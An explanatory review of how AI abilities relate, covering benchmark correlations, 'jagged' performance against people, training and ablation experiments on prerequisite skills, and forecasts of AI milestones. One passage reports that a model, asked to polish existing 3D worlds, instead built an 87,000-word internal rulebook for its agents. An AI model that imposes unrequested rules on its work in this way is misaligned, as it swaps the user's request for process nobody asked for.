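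As a better test, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what a model's training included.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test. They gave ten models three tasks adapted from tests that psychologists use with people. The models had to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their overall scores on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, though with only ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

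Unlike the overall score, scores on the pattern grids shown as pictures instead of text had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Yet the picture scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, among the six models tested on both. A broad ability seems to help with some unfamiliar tests, while visual puzzles depend on something else. This result fits neither of Epoch AI's two worlds in its pure form.

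### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short computer programs.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
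| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every company trained larger models on more text, so all their models improved in the same way. Companies then began to specialise. The last period starts with OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which gained most on hard mathematics and science.

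That explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. To see what chance would produce, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models, which destroys any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. This would happen more often with four models, so the last figure in the table can't even show that those models had a general factor. Krakauer himself says the change in this period is only descriptive.

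The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, comes from comparing eight models with seven. It may also be an effect of the benchmarks. As Krakauer notes, a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly full marks. The small differences that remain are largely luck, which lowers the correlations even if the abilities are as closely connected as before. In Haznitrama's sample of 156 models, which is recent enough to include many reasoning models, one factor still accounted for 75% of the variation.

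Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models improving at some abilities at the expense of others. After subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. Each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative remainders on others. With five tests, this constraint alone would make the average correlation about −0.25.

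Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated after the subtraction (0.59), and so were school arithmetic and short programs (0.53). Perhaps each pair shares an ability that the other pair uses less.

### Jagged abilities

Comparisons between language models and people show a much less orderly pattern. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described AI's performance at office work as "jagged", because the tasks a system could and couldn't do did not match the ones people found easy and hard. In April 2025 Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the leading models "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence; quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that the models were better than people at enough tasks to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to know when to trust them.

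The most striking contrasts involved mathematics. In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer remarked that models could win gold in mathematics Olympiads, yet until a couple of weeks earlier, OpenAI had not been able to say that ChatGPT could count the Rs in "strawberry". Models that could solve Olympiad problems also often misread the time on a picture of a clock with hands.

Many of these failures don't last. ChatGPT can now count the Rs. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored below 1% on its puzzle games, which people can solve without instructions. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and 99.9% with software tailored to OpenAI's models.

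Other failures have become less common but have not disappeared. Language models have long made up answers to questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model does this instead of replying that it doesn't know. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which would still be poor for a careful person.

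Well-known failures are a biased sample in two ways. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make models look more uneven than they are. Developers can also train their models to handle failures that become well known. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have learned to count letters in any word, or its developer may have trained it on that question. We could find out only by testing it on new words.

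### Mathematics and software engineering

Models also differ from one another in what they do best. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate scores for some subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
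|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record. Yet OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state of the art in software engineering, science and several other fields. Which of the two models is better at software depends partly on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis found that Astra led on Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer.

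These differences are small compared with the general improvement. According to Epoch AI, the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the subject scores rise at a similar rate, Astra's three-point deficit in software engineering equals less than three months of progress. The deficit may not be real, since the uncertainty in a single model's overall score is often two points or more in either direction. Both Astra and Fable 5.1 are far ahead of the best reasoning model of September 2024, which scored about 137 overall.

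### "Almost" general intelligence

Mollick returned to the subject in November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he points out, most actual jobs. By this standard, he thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI.

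Mollick tested the model on deliberately varied tasks. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console at the first attempt, although he could find no public instructions for this. It wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. When asked to do original research, it wrote a paper reporting that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

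The paper was also 182 pages long, because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism from other AI agents and had cut nothing. When Mollick asked for a website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It could fix each problem in minutes, but someone had to point the problem out first.

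Another of Mollick's projects went wrong in a similar way. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, Fable 5.2 directed a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. When Mollick told it to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones, it set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

Mollick concludes that the unevenness is now mostly in taste and judgment, rather than in simple errors or invented facts. This may be true of the tasks he tried, but he chose them himself, tried each only once or a few times, and judged most of the results by his own impression. Nobody has fully checked the research paper. Taste is also hard to score, and he asks whether the dull website showed a weakness in the model or his own failure to say what he wanted. A good editor would probably have known that 182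 pages was too long for a paper.

### Comparing models with people

The strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profile, because the studies of correlation compare models with one another, whereas someone who calls a model jagged is comparing it with people.

The invented scores at the start of this section show how both can be true. All four models read clocks very badly, scoring between 4 and 16, while an ordinary adult might score 95. The same adult might score 10 in mathematics and 5 in coding, well below all four models. If every model's clock score were 80 points higher, the scores would range from 84 to 96. The models would then read clocks about as well as people do, and their profile would be much less strange. Yet every correlation would be the same, and the first component would still account for 82% of the variation. Correlations depend only on how models differ from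 the average model, so they contain no information about how the average model compares with a person.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure that does include people. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. A result of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. They cap the results at 3 in either direction so that one very large advantage can't outweigh all the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that was equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, would have an index of 0.

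They illustrate the calculation with two Google models, a mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, an early set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both mathematics and the puzzles, so the two abilities rose together. Each model is still uneven, with a large advantage over people in mathematics and a much smaller one, or none, in the puzzles. The newer model is less uneven because it gained more on the puzzles, where the older one was weak.

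Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to show whether models are becoming less jagged in general. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics column uses a group of experts. If it used ordinary adults, the models' advantage in mathematics would be much greater, and both models would look more jagged.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that ten models' overall scores on psychological tests rose with their scores on standard benchmarks, but that most of the models had different difficulties from people. When 11 people took the box-searching test, they had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models had this record from the start, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored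 0.631 out of 1 in one version that used only pictures and 0.989 when the same information was also given in words.

The researchers then compared the order of difficulty of the conditions for each model with the order for people. For eight of the ten models, the two orders were unrelated or tended to be opposite. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose orders matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. Both were among the strongest models in the study, so the order of difficulty may become more like people's as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

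So a model that is better than another at mathematics is probably also better at reading clocks. But even if it is better at mathematics than most mathematicians, that is no reason to think it can read a clock as well as a child can.

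## Prerequisites that hold, and how to test for them

Some mental abilities do require others, in machines as well as in people. This claim is safest when one task includes another. Other claims need evidence, and comparing many models rarely settles them, because the better models are usually also larger and newer. An experiment is more useful because it can change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone.

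### When every part has to work

Suppose that a single mistake ruins a ten-step job and that mistakes at different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of its jobs (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it will finish about 90%. The same improvement would appear as a nine-point gain in a test of single steps, but as a change from usually failing to usually succeeding in a test of whole jobs.

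Alternative prerequisites have the opposite effect. If either of two independent routes is enough, and they work with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| Reliability of each part | Ten steps, all needed | Two routes, either enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 96% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.75% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.99% |

The last column assumes that the system notices when the first route has failed and tries the second. The middle column is too pessimistic if one weakness causes most of the mistakes, because the mistakes will then be concentrated in the same few jobs. It also leaves out corrections. A system that makes a mistake in 10% of steps but corrects half of those mistakes is effectively 95% reliable per step, so it finishes 60% of its jobs instead of 35%.

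*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a small diffusion model, a network that generates images, trained on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images left out some combinations, including small blue triangles. The network drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it kept drawing nearly everything in red until about the tenth. It began to produce small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, and did so quite suddenly.

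Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Progress looked sudden with this score, but smooth when the three probabilities were added instead. The suddenness therefore depends on the scoring method, but multiplying is the right method for a task that requires all three properties. Someone who asks for a small blue triangle can't use a small red one, even though its shape and size are right.

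Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for how long such abilities take to arrive. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each part in any time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all *n* parts after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* at 10%, a single part takes 22 steps to reach a 90% chance of being learned. An ability with ten parts takes 44 steps, and one with a hundred parts takes 66. So in this model, very complicated abilities are learned not long after simple ones. But real parts are rarely independent, and networks do forget.

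A system can also have all the parts and still be unable to combine them. In another run, every red shape in the training images was large and every blue one was small. The network then drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles, and further training on missing combinations did not fix this.

### Changing what a model learns first

Language models seem to learn simple tasks in much the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of models from four families, saved at intervals during training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chained these together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". When a task counted as learned once a model got 80% of its questions right, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81.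 The correlation was substantially lower when the threshold was set relative to each model's own best score.

In 54 of the 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. The three strongest exceptions all involved picking out the first letter of a word. Even when a composite task seems to include the simple ones, a model might learn "RUNNING" directly from text in capitals, without learning to capitalise words in general. It might also have failed a simple task for an unrelated reason, such as misreading the examples in the prompt.

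Liu's group only observed the order in which models learned tasks. Models that learn from similar web text may pick up common tasks before rare ones, whether or not the rare ones depend on them. To find out whether learning one task helps with another, researchers have to change the training.

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested whether learning one skill helps a model learn another, using small puzzles about chains of variables. For example, *r* is 1, *y* is the opposite of *r*, and *b* is the opposite of *y*, so *b* is 1. They trained one copy of a model only on questions about the third variable, and another on an equal mixture of questions about the first three. The second copy reached the same low error on the third variable in 35.9% fewer training steps.

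Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from one skill to another when training on both takes no more data than training on the second alone. They call the first skill a prerequisite, but this is a much weaker claim than saying the second is impossible without it. The copy that practised only on the third variable also learned it, but more slowly. It may have learned to work out the first two variables along the way, or it may have found a shortcut, such as counting the "opposites". Testing that copy on the first two variables would help show which.

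Some of the arrows were surprising. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without it. Working out the tens digit often does require adding the ones digits first, because of carrying. Perhaps both kinds of practice help the model line up the digits.

The diagram also depends on how researchers divide up the abilities. When Chen and colleagues treated types of instruction in one dataset as skills, 97.4% of the possible arrows appeared, but when they treated sources of legal text as skills, only 3.9% did. The arrows still helped them choose training data. A model with three billion parameters did better after training on one billion tokens (words or parts of words) chosen by their method than on three billion drawn evenly from the sources.

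More recent experiments have varied the order of training as well as the mixture. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science questions, one subject after the other.

| Training | Mathematics score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| One subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

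Of the 15.4 points between the two science scores in the lower rows, 12.9 come from the model losing science ability during the later mathematics training. Learning mathematics first added only 2.5 points, which could be chance, so the gap is weak evidence that science builds on mathematics for the model as it does at school. An experiment on training order therefore has to test the model after each stage, or forgetting will look like a missing prerequisite.

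### Removing part of a network

Researchers can also switch off part of a trained network and see which abilities it loses. Neuropsychologists learn from strokes in a similar way, but they can't choose which part of the brain is damaged.

The best-known example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They suspected that it came from induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to be predicted next. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs"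 is followed by "Dursley", so the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This usually helps, but it makes "Potter" harder to predict when Mrs Potter is first mentioned.

The first evidence was that induction heads and most in-context learning appeared abruptly at the same time, after the models had processed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. But a third change could have produced both. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would help with many things.

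So Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design, or architecture. In a standard transformer, an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. A model with a single layer can't do this, and such models showed very little in-context learning. The researchers let each head search by a blend of two labels, the token's own and its predecessor's:

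new *k*ⱼ = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the label (or "key") of token *j*, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. With this change, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training.

That result supports the link to induction heads, and it also shows that a slight change in architecture can remove a prerequisite. Anyone who had compared only standard transformers would have found, probably without exception, that substantial in-context learning required at least two layers.

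Finally, the researchers removed attention heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models that also had MLPs, the other usual kind of layer. The researchers did not run the test on their largest models.

Later experiments gave more complicated results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context* removed every induction head from three models and, as a control, removed the same number of other heads.

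That 2025 paper reports that the two smaller models fell to chance on its prediction task, while the largest, with three billion parameters, got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the other heads made little difference, so damage to the network alone does not explain the drop.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of several small models. This had a clear effect in three of them but a weak or undetectable one in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have done the same job there, and Olsson and colleagues had already seen signs that GPT-2 forms some induction heads by a different mechanism. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did about as much harm as removing the head, or more.

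Part of the disagreement is over whether "in-context learning" means predicting tokens late in a text, such as the 500th, or picking up a new task from a few examples, which is a different ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits in-context learning mainly to "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task, rather than to induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. But the other two models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, especially for predicting tokens late in a text.

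Removing a part from a trained network shows what that network uses. A network trained without that part might have learned the same ability another way, and people learn from context without attention heads.

### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

If mathematics draws on a general ability to reason, training a model on mathematics might improve its other abilities too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions, and the training favoured those that ended in the right answer.

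| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. The copies became about equally good at mathematics, but the reinforcement learning copy got better at coding and the other got worse. So whether training in mathematics improves coding can depend on the training method, even for the same model and problems. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations and word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. They explain the difference in coding by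 saying that reinforcement learning disturbs the model's existing abilities less.

Later work suggests that much of the difference came from training time and the amount of data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak transfer from supervised fine-tuning after one pass through its mathematics solutions. Over eight passes, scores in several other subjects dipped and then recovered. Coding ended at 55.1%, up from 37.5% before training, and instruction following at 68.9%, up from 64.2%. However, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

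In Ren's experiments, training the same model on long worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model probably learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. Weaker models gained little and mostly learned to write longer answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than supervised fine-tuning, with eight attempts at each problem instead of one worked solution. When they gave supervised fine-tuning as many attempts, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, it transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better when they mixed in a few solutions from a stronger model.

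Some of what these studies measure may not be reasoning. On a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, several of Hou's models scored around 1%, when guessing would give about 10%. Models that score so far below chance are probably giving answers in a form the scoring program can't read, in which case training that fixes the format will look like transfer.

The transfer can also be mostly one-way. When Yang and colleagues trained their model only on logic puzzles about knights, who tell the truth, and knaves, who lie, its mathematics score rose by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 it gained from training on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised its score on the logic puzzles by only 9 points, to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%.

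Yang and colleagues suggest that training on puzzles about liars improved the model's mathematics because the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, and almost any practice at reasoning brought out what it had learned. If so, the improvement doesn't show that mathematics depends on such puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other subjects, while logic and questions about tables, which are rarer in the original training text, improved much less.

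A gain after training shows that practicing one ability helps with another in that model, but it may help by bringing out something the model could nearly do already. The absence of a gain doesn't show that the two abilities are independent, either. A model has to be able to read to solve word problems, but if it already reads well, more reading practice won't raise its score. Researchers could test a requirement directly by preventing a model from acquiring the supposed prerequisite and seeing whether it could still learn the other ability.

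### Program code and ordinary reasoning

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found that models of different sizes and designs reason better in English after training on computer programs. Few people would have expected this. A common explanation, which *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) repeats, is that programs build large structures out of smaller ones, often with the same structure nested inside itself. A program also has to spell out steps that a prose writer would leave to the reader.

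*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and estimated that reasoning in ordinary language benefits most when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training text, so more code is not always better. Models trained on different amounts of code also differ in other ways, and the estimate may partly reflect those differences.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code directly, using 25%, 35% and 45%. Models trained on more code scored better on some science questions and on questions about social situations, but the extra code may have made them worse at reasoning about physical objects. Small models also did worse on two tests of understanding how sentences are related. All three shares are at or above the top of the range that the earlier study recommends, so the experiment can't show whether some code is better than none. The paper also warns that results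 from small models may not hold for larger ones.

The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on coding problems improved other kinds of reasoning in a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but may have hindered them in a model that had not.

Unlikely training material other than code can also help. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved a model's algebra, even though the model remained poor at the games. People reasoned for thousands of years before code existed, and if several kinds of practice can each improve reasoning, code is at most one of several alternatives.

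## Forecasting which abilities will arrive together

Anyone who forecasts several AI abilities at once makes assumptions about how they are connected, often without noticing. For example, a forecast that machines will do original mathematics by 2028 but won't understand diagrams until 2035 assumes that original mathematics doesn't require understanding diagrams. Simple rules of probability can expose such assumptions, and for some forecasts we can already check them against what happened.

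### What two probabilities imply about a third

If ability A requires ability B, the probability that machines will have A by a given date can't be higher than the probability that they will have B by then. Someone who gives A 40% and B 30% either thinks machines can have A without B or has made a mistake.

If we don't know how two abilities are connected, we usually can't calculate the chance of getting both from the chance of getting each. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that by 2035 a robot will be able to cook dinner in a kitchen it has never seen, and a 50% chance that a program will have written a prize-winning novel by then. The chance of both could be anything from 0 to 50%.

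| Connection between the milestones | Both | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each happens only if the other doesn't | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both depend on the pace of AI progress | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Each requires the other | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The third row assumes that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each milestone has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. In this example, neither cooking nor writing novels helps with the other. But the chance of both is 41% (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²), because fast progress would make both likely. In general, if two milestones have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of both is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

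The third row is probably the most realistic for AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had all expected slower progress. If forecasters underestimate many abilities at once, they are probably wrong about something the abilities share, such as the pace of progress. Multiplying the probabilities of AI milestones as if they were independent will therefore usually give too low a probability that they all arrive.

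Some direct evidence also suggests that abilities at office work improve together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well language models did over 6,000 work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the autumn of 2025. Performance rose gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But the study included only tasks that a language model could do in text, so we can't infer from its results whether cooking robots will arrive at the same time.

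### Several abilities, one date

Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) is one of the most widely quoted forecasting questions about AI. It appears on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, asks for a single system that can pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could pass easily. Separate systems reached some of the required levels years apart:

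| Test | Required level | Progress by separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 90% on a robust version | RoBERTa passed 90% on the original set in 2019, and another model did so on WinoGrande about two years later |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 beat the score in 2023, but outsiders can't check its training data |
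| Turing test | reliably pass a test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | in 2025 judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in five-minute chats |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | a specialised program finished the first level in 2018, after far more play |

RoBERTa's result came two months before the question opened. The game was still a problem five years later, although many people would find it easier than the SAT.

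Forecasters also changed their minds about which test would be hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test because it is the only one in which a person tries to make the machine fail. Later, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* said the question was still unresolved because of the Atari game. A trader quoted in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against success because of the game and the requirement for one unified system.

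Suppose each of the four tests has an 80% chance of having been passed by some date. The chance that all four have been passed by then is 41% if the results are independent, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on how they are related. The chance that a single system can pass all four is the same or lower, because four specialised programs wouldn't count. Metaculus says the system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem and describe what it sees during the game.

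After Deep Blue, requiring several unlike abilities in one machine made sense, because neither a chess program nor a collection of narrow programs could meet that requirement. But the forecast date then depends on whichever test is passed last, and that test may be late only because nobody is working on it. A company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to train it on a 1984 video game. When that earlier market opened, the median forecast for passing all four tests was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus median was 19 April 2027 by August 2025, and 17 October 2027 two months later. Language models improved quickly over this period, so the later dates may reflect expectations about one Atari game more than expectations about AI in general.

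The site's related forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, users expected superintelligent AI to follow the weakly general system by a median of 32.8 months, which would be around July 2030. But their median date for a stronger form of general AI was June 2033. If superintelligence requires that stronger form, it can't come three years earlier. These forecasts may still be consistent, because different people answered the questions and medians don't have to add up. The definition of the stronger form also includes a robot that can assemble a model car, and a system might be superintelligent in other ways without being able to do that.

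Other forecasts combine abilities more loosely. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey in which economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI can do years of research in days, produce work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and act as independently as a chief executive. An AI that could run a company but wrote mediocre novels would match only part of the description.

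*2025 in AI predictions* reports that Anthropic expected AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027 that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use any computer interface, work alone for weeks and interact with the physical world. Physical interaction seems the least connected to the other abilities, but it may have come partly as a by-product of general progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that in August 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not make a four-legged robot do a set of tasks on its own, and people using its help took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes, which Clark attributes to scaling up general-purpose models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is a company's account of its own product.

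### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking about two milestones that sound almost the same. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

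An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers' answers put it decades later:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

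The gap also appears in nearer-term forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2037.

AI Impacts (2022) asked survey respondents when "machines could be built to carry out the task", so a machine would count even if nobody bought it. The common explanation that businesses will take a long time to adopt the machines therefore doesn't fit the question, although some respondents may have been thinking about adoption anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, and a contributor to *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* also expects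 adoption to follow feasibility.

Another possibility is that the words bring different things to mind. A "task" sounds short and well defined, like an item on a benchmark, while "surgeon" or "teacher" suggests a whole working life, including deciding what to do next. People may not count that deciding as a task, though it is one. The survey asked different people the two questions, so few respondents, if any, contradicted themselves.

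Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the latest survey, reports that the researchers who ran it aren't sure why the gap between the two dates, 2042 and 2098, is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Anyone who quotes only one of the dates is therefore choosing a forecast that may depend heavily on how the question was worded.

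Other people's forecasts separate abilities more consistently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. If the two groups were the same people, at least 34% of them would expect AI to be capable of the discovery but not of that much of their work. Those expectations are coherent, since discovering a drug doesn't involve rewiring a house or calming a frightened patient.

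Anthropic's staff were much more confident, at 91% for the discovery and over half for their own work. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups mostly agreed about what would follow from the abilities, even though they disagreed about how soon the abilities would arrive.

### Olympiad gold

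The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils. In 2022 two researchers who study the risks of AI, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, published forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. This is consistent with his 8% for a gold medal, because solving five of the six problems is usually enough for gold, and sometimes four is. One commenter pointed out that in 2015 a program could have scored 35 points with special methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation, without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

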